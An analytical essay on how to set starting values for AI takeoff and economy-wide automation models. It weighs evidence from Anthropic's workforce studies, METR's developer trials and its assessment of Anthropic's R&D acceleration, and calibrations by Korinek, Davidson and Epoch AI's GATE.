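AI saves about 2 percent of working hours across the American economy, but far more at the companies that build it. Takeoff models need a separate starting value for AI research because automated research produces better AI, which then automates more of the research. A modeller who used the economy-wide average would assume that AI speeds up research by only about 2 percent, and could miss an acceleration that is already under way.

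### Six agent hours for every human hour

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, AI agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary of the study (Park 2026, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*).

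AI does not do 86 percent, or six hours in every seven, of Anthropic's work. If it had taken over that share of what the staff used to do, and they had spent the freed time on the rest, the company would be getting through seven times as much work per person. By the same arithmetic, the research organisation would be working 20 times as fast. But the best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to.

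The ratio is so high partly because of how the study counts hours. Park explains that each employee counts for 40 hours a week, while an agent's hours include the time it spends generating text and using tools. If an agent starts other agents, the study adds their hours together, so ten agents that each search the code for six minutes count as one hour. The count excludes waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter ones. It also excludes agents that no employee is running interactively, so the ratio understates how much agents do overall.

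Even a perfect count of agent hours would not give the automated share, because an hour of an agent's time does not replace an hour of a person's. Suppose ten engineers work a combined 400 hours a week and their agents work 2,400. The agents spend 2,000 hours on failed attempts, checking one another's work, and experiments that nobody would have run by hand. In the other 400, they do work that used to take the engineers 100 hours. The agents work six times as many hours as the engineers, but they have automated 25 percent of the engineers' old work.

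Output per person rose. Wilmers and colleagues found that engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025. Sales staff closed more deals and lawyers processed more contracts. Because the company had also tripled in size within a year, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Adopters added much more code after they started using agents, and the agents' code was no more likely to be deleted or reverted than code the same people wrote themselves. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, and some may have done so because they were about to start a big coding project, which would have increased their output anyway.

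Anthropic did not release the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check these results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market at the time.

### Waiting for a person

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude sessions at Anthropic spent 80 percent of their elapsed time waiting for a person to respond. It concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck.

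*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates how long people would need to read what their agents write in a week: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours comes to more than six million words. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers must be leaving nearly all of this text unread and relying on tests, summaries and other agents.

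This creates new work, which the study calls meta-work and which includes writing instructions for agents, reviewing their plans and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Bot Mutiny describes the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, but the figure comes from a classifier that labeled one-line summaries of chats, so it doesn't measure hours. Still, managing agents takes time, which reduces the speed-up from any given amount of automation.

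### Delegation and the share of code

In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, published in December 2025, most of the engineers and researchers Anthropic surveyed said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work. Respondents also said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work and were about 50 percent more productive with it. These answers are compatible because if AI makes 60 percent of the work a little more than twice as fast, the whole job goes 1.5 times as fast, even if people never hand over a task completely.

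The survey is too old to give a starting value for late 2026, because Anthropic collected the answers when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were current. Anthropic also notes that its engineers have early access to new tools and work in a relatively stable field. The survey does show that AI can be involved in most of a job while taking over very little of it.

The share of code that AI writes is much higher. At Anthropic it is about 80 percent, though The State of AI warns that this figure relies on people, who still do a great deal of reviewing and testing and take responsibility for failures. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but its share can rise without AI replacing any human coding. If engineers write as much code as before and agents add four times that amount, total output is five times what it was, close to the rise in Anthropic's commits, and AI writes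 80 percent of the code. This is an extreme case, since Anthropic's engineers clearly do hand over coding they used to do, but the share of old coding work that AI has taken over could still be well below 80 percent.

Writing code is only part of AI research, which also involves choosing questions, designing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on several kinds of research work and found that the models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation. The models do worse when the work depends on judgement, as with the evaluations they designed for METR. Newsroom America reports that they were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

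Part of the reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check the answer. It is harder to use for training a model to choose research directions, because nobody knows for months whether a choice was good. Kinniment and colleagues find models improving on tasks that are hard to score, but for now a modeller should not extend the 80 percent figure from code to research as a whole.

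### From a share to a speed-up

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours without AI. AI then does a share $s$ of the work, and that part goes $k$ times as fast, counting the time people spend on instructions and checks. The project now takes $100(1-s)$ hours for the rest of the work and $100s/k$ hours for AI's part, so the overall speed is

$$v = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

times what it was. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI's part takes no time at all, the speed is $1/(1-s)$, the form that METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses.

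Suppose that coding takes 40 percent of research time and AI does 80 percent of the coding instantly. AI's share of the research is 0.4 times 0.8, or 32 percent, and research goes 1/0.68, or 1.47, times as fast. If people also spend a fifth of the original coding time instructing the AI and checking its work, research goes only 1.32 times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, research would go only 1.67 times as fast.

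The formula also works backwards. From a measured speed-up $v$, the share is

$$s = \frac{1 - 1/v}{1 - 1/k}$$

A speed-up of 1.3 implies a share of at least 23 percent, which is the value when AI's part takes no time. If $k$ is 5, the share is 29 percent. If $k$ is 2, it is 46 percent, but most economists would call that augmentation, because people still spend half as long on that work as before. In every case, AI saves 23 percent of the old hours, a figure that can be compared directly with the 2.2 percent for the American economy.

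The formula assumes that research always needs the same mix of work, that people can move freely from automated work to the remaining work, and that nothing else delays the project. All three assumptions can fail in practice, and the resulting errors go in different directions.

The speed-up is smaller if people cannot switch between coding and other work. For example, a laboratory might have 40 engineers who only write code and 60 researchers who do everything else. If every project needs both kinds of work in the same proportions, the laboratory gains nothing from faster coding, because the researchers were already fully occupied.

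If the mix of work can change, the speed-up can be larger. When coding becomes nearly free, a team can test ten ideas instead of arguing about which one to test. Davidson's upper limit on output, $1/(1-x)^3$ for an automated share $x$, allows for some of this. He chose it for a whole economy, but applying it to research gives an idea of how much the assumption matters:

| Measured speed-up | Share implied, fixed mix of work | Share implied, Davidson's upper limit |
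|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 23 percent | 8 percent |
| 1.7 times | 41 percent | 16 percent |
| 2 times | 50 percent | 21 percent |
| 3 times | 67 percent | 31 percent |

So the 23 percent is a minimum only if the mix of work is fixed.

Anthropic's output suggests that the mix of work does change when AI speeds up coding. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer researchers' speed-up from the amount of code they produce, using assumptions that some of his colleagues reject. Readers of his analysis worked through the strictest version, which assumes that each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If that other work used to take half of people's time, they can at most double their code, however fast AI writes it. But commits per engineer at Anthropic rose fivefold. AI may have sped up the other work too, or commits may have become smaller, but much of the extra code is probably also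 worth less than the code people wrote when it took longer to write.

Computing power also limits how much AI can speed up development. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for people's work and four for experiments running on chips. If AI makes people's work 1.47 times as fast, the six weeks shrink to just over four, but the experiments still take four, so the whole project goes only 1.24 times as fast. In a laboratory whose chips are already fully used, faster coding may do little more than lengthen the queue of experiments, unless AI also finds better experiments to run or reduces the computing power each one needs.

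### What developers believe and what the clock shows

The most direct way to measure a speed-up is to time people with and without AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

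The slowdown result is out of date because it was measured with tools from early 2025. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, returning developers took roughly 18 percent less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2 times, and new recruits took about 4 percent less. Neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. In its February progress report, METR (2026) presents the new data as part of a search for better measures, because the trials had stopped working well. Many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so they kept those tasks out of the experiment. If, as seems likely, AI helped most on those tasks, the trial underestimates the speed-up. Agents also make it harder to time tasks, because a developer can start one and work on something else while it runs.

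The first trial's more lasting result is that people misjudged their own speed, because most current figures are self-reports. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median participant said that AI tools made them three times as fast. Participants reported a smaller change in the value of their work, a median of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR expects speed to overstate value, which makes sense if people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff gave lower answers than other participants, which is one of several reasons METR gives for doubting the size of the reported gains.

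Reports from Anthropic's staff raise the same problem. In a LessWrong thread, the user wunan quoted one of the company's system cards, which gives a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x among its heaviest users. One commenter disbelieved these figures, citing METR's first trial. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could have influenced the answers.

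I would not throw self-reports out entirely, one might say, but a factor of three needs support from something other than memory.

### How fast Anthropic's models improve

Another approach is to measure how quickly a developer's models improve, rather than rely on what its staff say about their own speed. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their best guess is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

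Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

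METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of this acceleration. A company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. Readers can't verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

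The result surprised people who follow the question closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic said in an August document that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document.

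The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had reached the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

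The different kinds of evidence give very different speed-ups:

| Evidence | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Time per task | 0.84 |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | Time per task | about 1.2 |
| METR's survey, 2026 | Speed, as people judge it | 3 |
| METR's survey, 2026 | Value of work, as people judge it | 1.4 to 2 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, October 2026 | Improvement of models, from all causes | about 2 |

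The trials cover ordinary software development with older tools, so they are weak evidence of how much work is automated at an AI laboratory in late 2026. The assessment comes closest to the evidence needed for a takeoff model, but it covers only one company and the kinds of task that benchmarks can test.

### The AI Futures model

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will reach milestones such as Automated Coder and superintelligence. Automated Coder is AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's predictions depend heavily on the feedback loop.

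In the model, the automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default, the curve levels off at 105 percent, because one that levelled off at 100 percent would never reach full automation. The modellers therefore have to decide how much effective compute Automated Coder requires. They originally based this on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon Automated Coder would need.

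In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) switched to a forecasting method they prefer, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. They then extend the trend from today's uplift to the uplift they expect from Automated Coder.

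A small error in a low early value can greatly change a forecast, as METR's survey shows. Participants put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times its old level in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. Subtracting 1 leaves gains of 0.3 and 1, so the gain doubled about every seven months. At that pace the figure for March 2027 would be 4.3, but participants forecast 2.5. If the true value for March 2025 was 1.1, which the first developer trial makes plausible, the doubling time is under four months.

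The newest starting value comes from METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute 80 percent of the twofold acceleration to AI and conclude that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$. That estimate puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario of a very fast takeoff.

If research needs a fixed mix of work, a factor of 1.7 implies that AI saves at least 41 percent of the old research hours. With Davidson's upper limit, a share of 16 percent would be enough. Both calculations assume that the speed of progress is proportional to the speed of research. They also leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, which would raise both shares. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for the acceleration reduces AI's part to about 1.3, and the share under a fixed mix to 24 percent.

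Changing this one input moved the forecasts by years. In December 2025, the group had pushed its forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years from its previous model, largely because it expected smaller speed-ups before that point. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. At that milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. After METR's assessment, all the forecasters expected that milestone in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down.

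## Turning the evidence into a starting value

One new estimate of how much AI speeds up progress at Anthropic brought the AI Futures forecasts forward by years. Models of the whole economy can be just as sensitive to their starting values, which take more steps to work out because nobody has measured the automated share directly. The fullest recent attempt to estimate one is Korinek and colleagues' September 2026 calibration.

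### From 14 percent to 0.7 percent

In the calibration for mid-2026, AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people use it for 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, so AI takes part in 1.4 percent of all work. Nearly all of that work is in cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4 percent of workers, so AI takes part in 2.2 percent of cognitive work.

How much of this AI carries out by itself depends on the delegation share, which differs between the three scenarios:

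| Scenario | Delegation share | Automated share of all work | Automated share of cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 50 percent | 0.7 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Substantial | 75 percent | 1.05 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Extreme | 90 percent | 1.26 percent | 2.0 percent |

Each scenario keeps its delegation share constant until 2030. Korinek and colleagues chose 50 percent to resemble current chatbot use, and 90 percent for a world in which people mostly use agents. The first row is therefore the best guide to mid-2026, since the last row assumes people already use AI mostly through agents. The first row is still slightly low, because the 14 percent is average observed exposure, which already counts assistive use at half weight. Undoing that discount raises the automated share from 0.7 to about 1 percent of all work.

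### How firm the two inputs are

Korinek and colleagues chose 10 percent for diffusion by judgement, without a formula. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent weighted by employment, and workers used generative AI for their own tasks in 23 percent of firms. Korinek and colleagues argue that these figures overstate diffusion because firms that adopt AI use it for few tasks, and for only some instances of each. Someone else could defend 5 percent, because most firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, or 20 percent, because the large firms that use AI most also do much of the work.

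The 14 percent, which they call conservative, comes from data on the use of one company's product, Claude. They defend it by pointing out that Claude use is concentrated in the same occupations as AI use in surveys of workers. That supports the ranking of occupations but not the 14 percent itself.

Both inputs describe late 2025, although the model treats them as values for mid-2026. In the substantial scenario, the share of work done with AI doubles in the first year. At that pace, figures seven months out of date would be about a third too low. But the Census Bureau's measure of AI use by firms hardly changed between December and May, so the diffusion figure may have needed little correction.

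A bigger problem is that workers report nearly six times as much AI use as the 1.4 percent in the model. In the quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, people did about 8 percent of their work with AI in spring 2026. If AI affected only 14 percent of tasks, people would have to use it for about 60 percent of all instances of those tasks to reach 8 percent. That is hard to believe, because the same survey found AI use spread thinly over many tasks. More likely, people use AI for many kinds of work that do not pass the threshold in Claude's records. If AI affected 30 percent of tasks, a diffusion share of 28 percent would be enough.

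The model always multiplies the two inputs, so today's productivity depends only on their product. The split between them still affects a forecast, because each input follows its own curve towards its own ceiling.

### A check against productivity

The model also gives a rough formula for how much AI has raised productivity since before its use spread:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

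Here $s_L$ is labour's share of income (0.6), $m$ is the affected share of tasks, $d$ is the diffusion share, and $a$ is the gain on each instance done with AI, measured as a natural logarithm. A gain of 0.30 means work goes about 1.35 times as fast, and 0.45 means about 1.57 times. The scenarios use starting gains between these values, so in them AI has raised productivity by 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30, or 0.25 percent, at the low end and by 0.38 percent at the high end.

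Without AI, productivity in the model grows by 1 percent a year. All AI use so far would therefore be worth three to five months of ordinary growth, far too little to stand out in national statistics. In an economy that produces over $30 trillion a year, that is roughly $75 billion to $115 billion.

The calculation is a useful test of other starting values:

| Share of all work done with AI | Productivity gain, if each instance gains 0.30 |
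|---|---|
| 1.4 percent (Korinek and colleagues) | 0.25 percent |
| 8 percent (survey of workers) | 1.5 percent |
| 40 percent (a high rating of what AI could do) | 7.2 percent |

The gain in the last row would equal seven extra years of ordinary growth, so again the ratings cannot be used to measure current use. But a gain of 1.5 percent spread over the years since ChatGPT came out would be about 0.4 percentage points a year. Other changes could easily hide a gain that small, so the check cannot show whether people do 1.4 or 8 percent of their work with AI.

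It also depends on the gain per instance, and estimates of that vary even more. Korinek and colleagues took their values from field trials and leading firms. Another estimate, based on conversations with Claude, is 1.6, which would mean the work gets done five times as fast. With that gain, the 1.4 percent of work in the model would raise productivity by about 1.3 percent, nearly as much as the 8 percent does in the table.

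Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, finds the same problem when comparing Acemoglu's forecast with one based on Anthropic's usage data. In both forecasts AI reaches roughly 18 to 20 percent of wages, but their growth predictions differ about sixteenfold because laboratory experiments show work going 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. Reports from individuals are similarly high. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* contrasts developers' reports of 5 to 10 times speed-ups from coding agents with national statistics that show little effect.

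The lower gains are more plausible for the average worker. The time savings in the survey of workers amount to a gain of 0.30 on the logarithmic scale. So the survey supports the gain that Korinek and colleagues assume in their modest scenario, but not the share of work they assume is done with AI.

### How far the starting value moves the forecast

In the substantial scenario, diffusion rises from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 40 percent at the start of 2030. On a logistic curve, the odds are easier to follow than the percentage. At 10 percent, people do one instance with AI for every nine without it. At 40 percent, they do two for every three, so the odds have grown sixfold. Applying the same sixfold growth to other starting values shows how much an error today would matter:

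| Diffusion, mid-2026 | Diffusion, start of 2030 | Work done with AI, of all work | Automated share of cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 24 percent | 7 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 40 percent | 12 percent | 14 percent |
| 20 percent | 60 percent | 18 percent | 22 percent |

The other inputs are the same as in the substantial scenario. Doubling the first guess from 10 to 20 percent is enough to reach the diffusion that Korinek and colleagues assume in their extreme scenario. The survey of firms shows that 5, 10 and 20 percent are all defensible.

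Their published results for 2030 do not vary this much, because they choose the 2030 values directly and let the slope adjust. Output in 2030 depends almost entirely on how much work AI does by then, so a different starting value would mainly change how quickly the economy gets there. A rough estimate of the present is therefore enough for their purposes, but a modeller who measures a slope and extends it needs a more accurate one.

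The scenarios are still close together in the first year. By mid-2027, people do 1.9 percent of all work with AI in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial one and 4.5 percent in the extreme one. All three are below the 8 percent that workers already reported in spring 2026. The extreme scenario reaches 8 percent in early 2028 and the substantial one in spring 2029. Starting from the survey of workers instead of the published calibration therefore puts the present almost three years further along the substantial path.

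That does not mean the economy is ahead of the extreme scenario, because the growth rate matters too. The hours workers save with AI have been growing by about a third a year, close to the 37 percent growth in AI-assisted work in the modest scenario's first year. If the share of work done with AI starts at 8 percent and initially grows by a third a year, with all cognitive work as its ceiling, it reaches about 20 percent of all work at the start of 2030. That is between the substantial scenario's 12 percent and the extreme scenario's 30 percent. A forecaster who starts from a different survey could therefore reach 20 percent with much slower growth than either scenario assumes.

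### A curve with a different measure at each end

A more basic flaw in the curve for affected tasks is that part of its rise between 2026 and 2030 comes from a change of measure. The 2026 value of 14 percent is based on what people use Claude for, while the 2030 values of 20, 30 and 50 percent are based on the 2023 ratings of what AI could do. Korinek and colleagues describe those three values as the low end, the middle and near the high end of the ratings.

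The raters thought that language models with some added software could already help with about 30 percent of tasks in 2023. On that measure, the substantial scenario requires no progress in AI between now and 2030, only that people start using AI for tasks the raters thought suitable years ago. The slope of the curve would then mostly reflect adoption rather than the speed at which AI is improving.

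One way to repair the curve is to use ratings at both its start and its end. If AI affects 30 percent of tasks today, diffusion has to be about 4.7 percent for people to do 1.4 percent of all work with AI. The odds of using AI then have to grow nearly fourteenfold by 2030, instead of sixfold, to reach the same result. Output in 2030 would hardly change, but the forecast would depend entirely on how quickly people adopt AI.

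Answers to the paper's own survey offer another repair. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. They published the answers for four of them:

| Task | AI can already do it | AI will do it by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Write routine business emails and documents | 53 percent | 75 percent |
| Build a working software product | 24 percent | 58 percent |
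| Run a small online business without employees | 19 percent | 52 percent |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12 percent | 39 percent |

They convert answers about 2030 into a share of work by treating the eight tasks together as 95 percent of knowledge work. If the four unpublished tasks drew similar answers on average, the same conversion puts AI's reach at about 16 percent of all work today and 33 percent in 2030. Those values happen to be close to the substantial scenario's 14 and 30 percent, and they use one measure throughout. But they are opinions, and most respondents have presumably never built a software product.

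Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed the model thought even the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data, while others saw the extreme one as a thought experiment. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and present them as a way to compare assumptions. The scenarios' starting values are good enough for that purpose but were not designed to show how far automation has progressed.

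### Davidson's dollar rule

Davidson used market value instead of counting tasks, and valued each 1 percent of cognitive tasks at about $500 billion a year. He concluded that the AI of 2023 was still below 1 percent because estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, though he did not know how reliable those estimates were.

The rule is simple and avoids arguments about how to define a task, but market size is a poor input. Sales measure what customers pay for AI, which can be a small fraction of what the work is worth. If AI does a $60 job for 60 cents, $5 billion in sales could represent $500 billion of human work. Davidson acknowledged that AI might add more to output than its market size. Sales also depend on how much people use AI. If they used it far less than its abilities allowed, sales would be low even if AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work.

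The rule also values automated work at the full wage, as if AI cost nothing and the people it freed were just as productive elsewhere. Korinek and colleagues count only the gain on each instance. If that gain is 0.30, people would have to do about 3.3 percent of all work with AI to add as much to output as Davidson expects from automating 1 percent. A modeller who converts dollars into a share of tasks therefore needs to know how much AI saves on each task.

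Time savings are a better input than sales. American workers earn roughly $18 trillion a year and report saving 2.2 percent of their hours, which is worth about $400 billion. Davidson's rule, scaled to the American economy, converts this to 2.2 percent of cognitive tasks. AI already provides these savings, so 2.2 percent is a floor for his capability curve in the United States. This floor depends on workers' own estimates, and other countries may be further behind.

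Even so, the evidence suggests that Davidson's Full Takeoff Model needs a new starting value. With its default settings, the model does not reach 1 percent automation until about 2029. The 1 percent cutoff that Davidson used in 2023 to discard implausible inputs would now exclude values that fit the evidence.

### Where GATE's 10 percent comes from

Epoch AI's *GATE* starts in 2025 with 10 percent of tasks automated and lets users choose any value from 5 to 20 percent. Neither piece of evidence behind the 10 percent figure concerns language models, though the figure looks like a high estimate of what AI does.

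The first is spending on computing, which rose from nothing to about 0.1 percent of world output by the 2000s. Epoch AI found that computers would have to perform 10 percent of tasks for that much spending to make sense in the model. The second is a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that automation changed the mix of tasks in American production by about 10 percent between 1987 and 2017, after allowing for new tasks.

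The 10 percent therefore covers payroll software, spreadsheets and other automation that came before modern AI. A base year of 2024 excludes all of this, so GATE's 10 percent is not comparable with the 1.4 percent of Korinek and colleagues, and the difference is not evidence that AI's share fell. GATE also defines its initial value as the fraction of tasks that computers can automate, yet infers it from actual spending. The inference works only if people already use computers wherever doing so is profitable.

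This matters less than it might because of the shape of GATE's curve. The automated fraction stays at its initial value until AI systems pass a threshold of effective compute. It then rises by the same amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute until it reaches 100 percent. With default settings, the threshold is nearly five orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the start of 2025. Using more compute to run a model can close part of that gap, but whatever chatbots have automated so far probably does not appear on the curve.

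Raising GATE's starting value from 5 to 20 percent has little effect on later milestones. The model reaches 50 percent automation with about 0.6 orders of magnitude less effective compute, or roughly a year earlier if effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. In the logistic model, raising diffusion from 5 to 20 percent changes the 2030 value from 24 to 60 percent. The initial difference grows through 2030 on the logistic curve but shrinks along GATE's straight line. For GATE, the threshold and the computation needed for full automation matter much more than the initial 10 percent.

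### Cunningham's models of AI research

METR economist Tom Cunningham also worked on models of automation in 2026, but they cover AI research rather than the share of work automated across the economy. METR (2026) describes *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which he wrote with eight other economists, as a series of simple models of how AI may speed up its own development. The paper examines whether the rapid growth in AI's abilities will accelerate.

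Another of these models, from Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), bears directly on how to measure a starting value. It compares an AI agent that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Cunningham and Shetty built it to help measure what autonomous agents contribute, because many researchers say that agents only pick the low-hanging fruit.

Suppose an orchard has 60 low apples that take a person one minute each to pick and 40 high ones that take ten minutes each. A robot that picks all the low apples has picked 60 percent of the crop but saved only 60 of 460 minutes, or 13 percent of the work. Counting improvements to an algorithm, or lines of code, could overstate the automated share of research in the same way.

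### The evidence side by side

Most disagreements about the starting value come from using evidence about one term of the formula as if it measured another:

| Evidence | What it measures | Current value | Term it informs | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task ratings | Work that AI could speed up twofold | 15 to 47 percent of tasks (2023), 40 percent of working time (2026) | Feasible share | Too high, because people may still do half of each task |
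| GDPval | Single deliverables at least as good as a professional's | 85 percent of comparisons | Feasible share of self-contained digital tasks | Too high, because of hidden errors and unusually clear instructions |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects completed | 15.8 percent | Feasible share of whole projects | Too low for the newest AI, probably too high for projects inside companies |
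| Records of Claude use | Working time in tasks that people use Claude for | 14 percent of all work, 22 percent of cognitive work | Affected share | Too low, because it covers one company's AI and discounts assistive use |
| Patterns of Claude use | Use in which Claude does the task itself | About half in chat, three quarters through the API | Delegation share | Unclear, because people may redo the work and API records omit much of the back-and-forth |
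| Survey of firms | Firms that use AI for anything | 18 percent, or 32 percent by employment | Diffusion share | Much too high if used directly |
| Survey of workers, use | Work that people do with AI | About 8 percent | Affected share times diffusion share | Unclear, because it relies on memory and misses AI that works unattended |
| Survey of workers, savings | Working hours saved | 2.2 percent | Check on the whole formula | Unclear, for the same reasons |
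| Jobs and productivity | Changes across the economy | No clear overall effect | Upper limit on the automated share | Too low, because effects take time to appear |
| Progress at Anthropic | Speed-up that METR's evidence attributes to AI | About 1.7 times | Starting value for AI research | Unclear, because it covers one company and tasks that benchmarks can test |

### Capability models and economic models

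An economic model needs the share of work that people now do with AI and the gain from each use. The survey of workers is the best single source for both. If AI does half of the 8 percent by itself, as it does in chat, the automated share is about 4 percent, compared with 0.7 percent in the published calibration. The one-half figure is the weaker part of this estimate, because it comes from Claude's records and the survey does not cover how much work people delegate to AI.

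A capability model needs the feasible share, and surveys of use can give only a floor for it. The closest estimate comes from multiplying the share of work that is digital by the share of that digital work AI can do to a professional standard. Purely digital work takes up about 49 percent of American working time, according to ratings by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga. The feasible share is therefore 8 percent of all work if AI can do the same share of digital work as it can of freelance projects, or 42 percent if the GDPval figure applies instead.

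Neither test sampled digital work as a whole, so this range is only a rough guide. It also includes values above and below the 20 percent at which Davidson's takeoff begins. To narrow the range, researchers would have to find out how much office work resembles a self-contained GDPval task and how much resembles a whole project.
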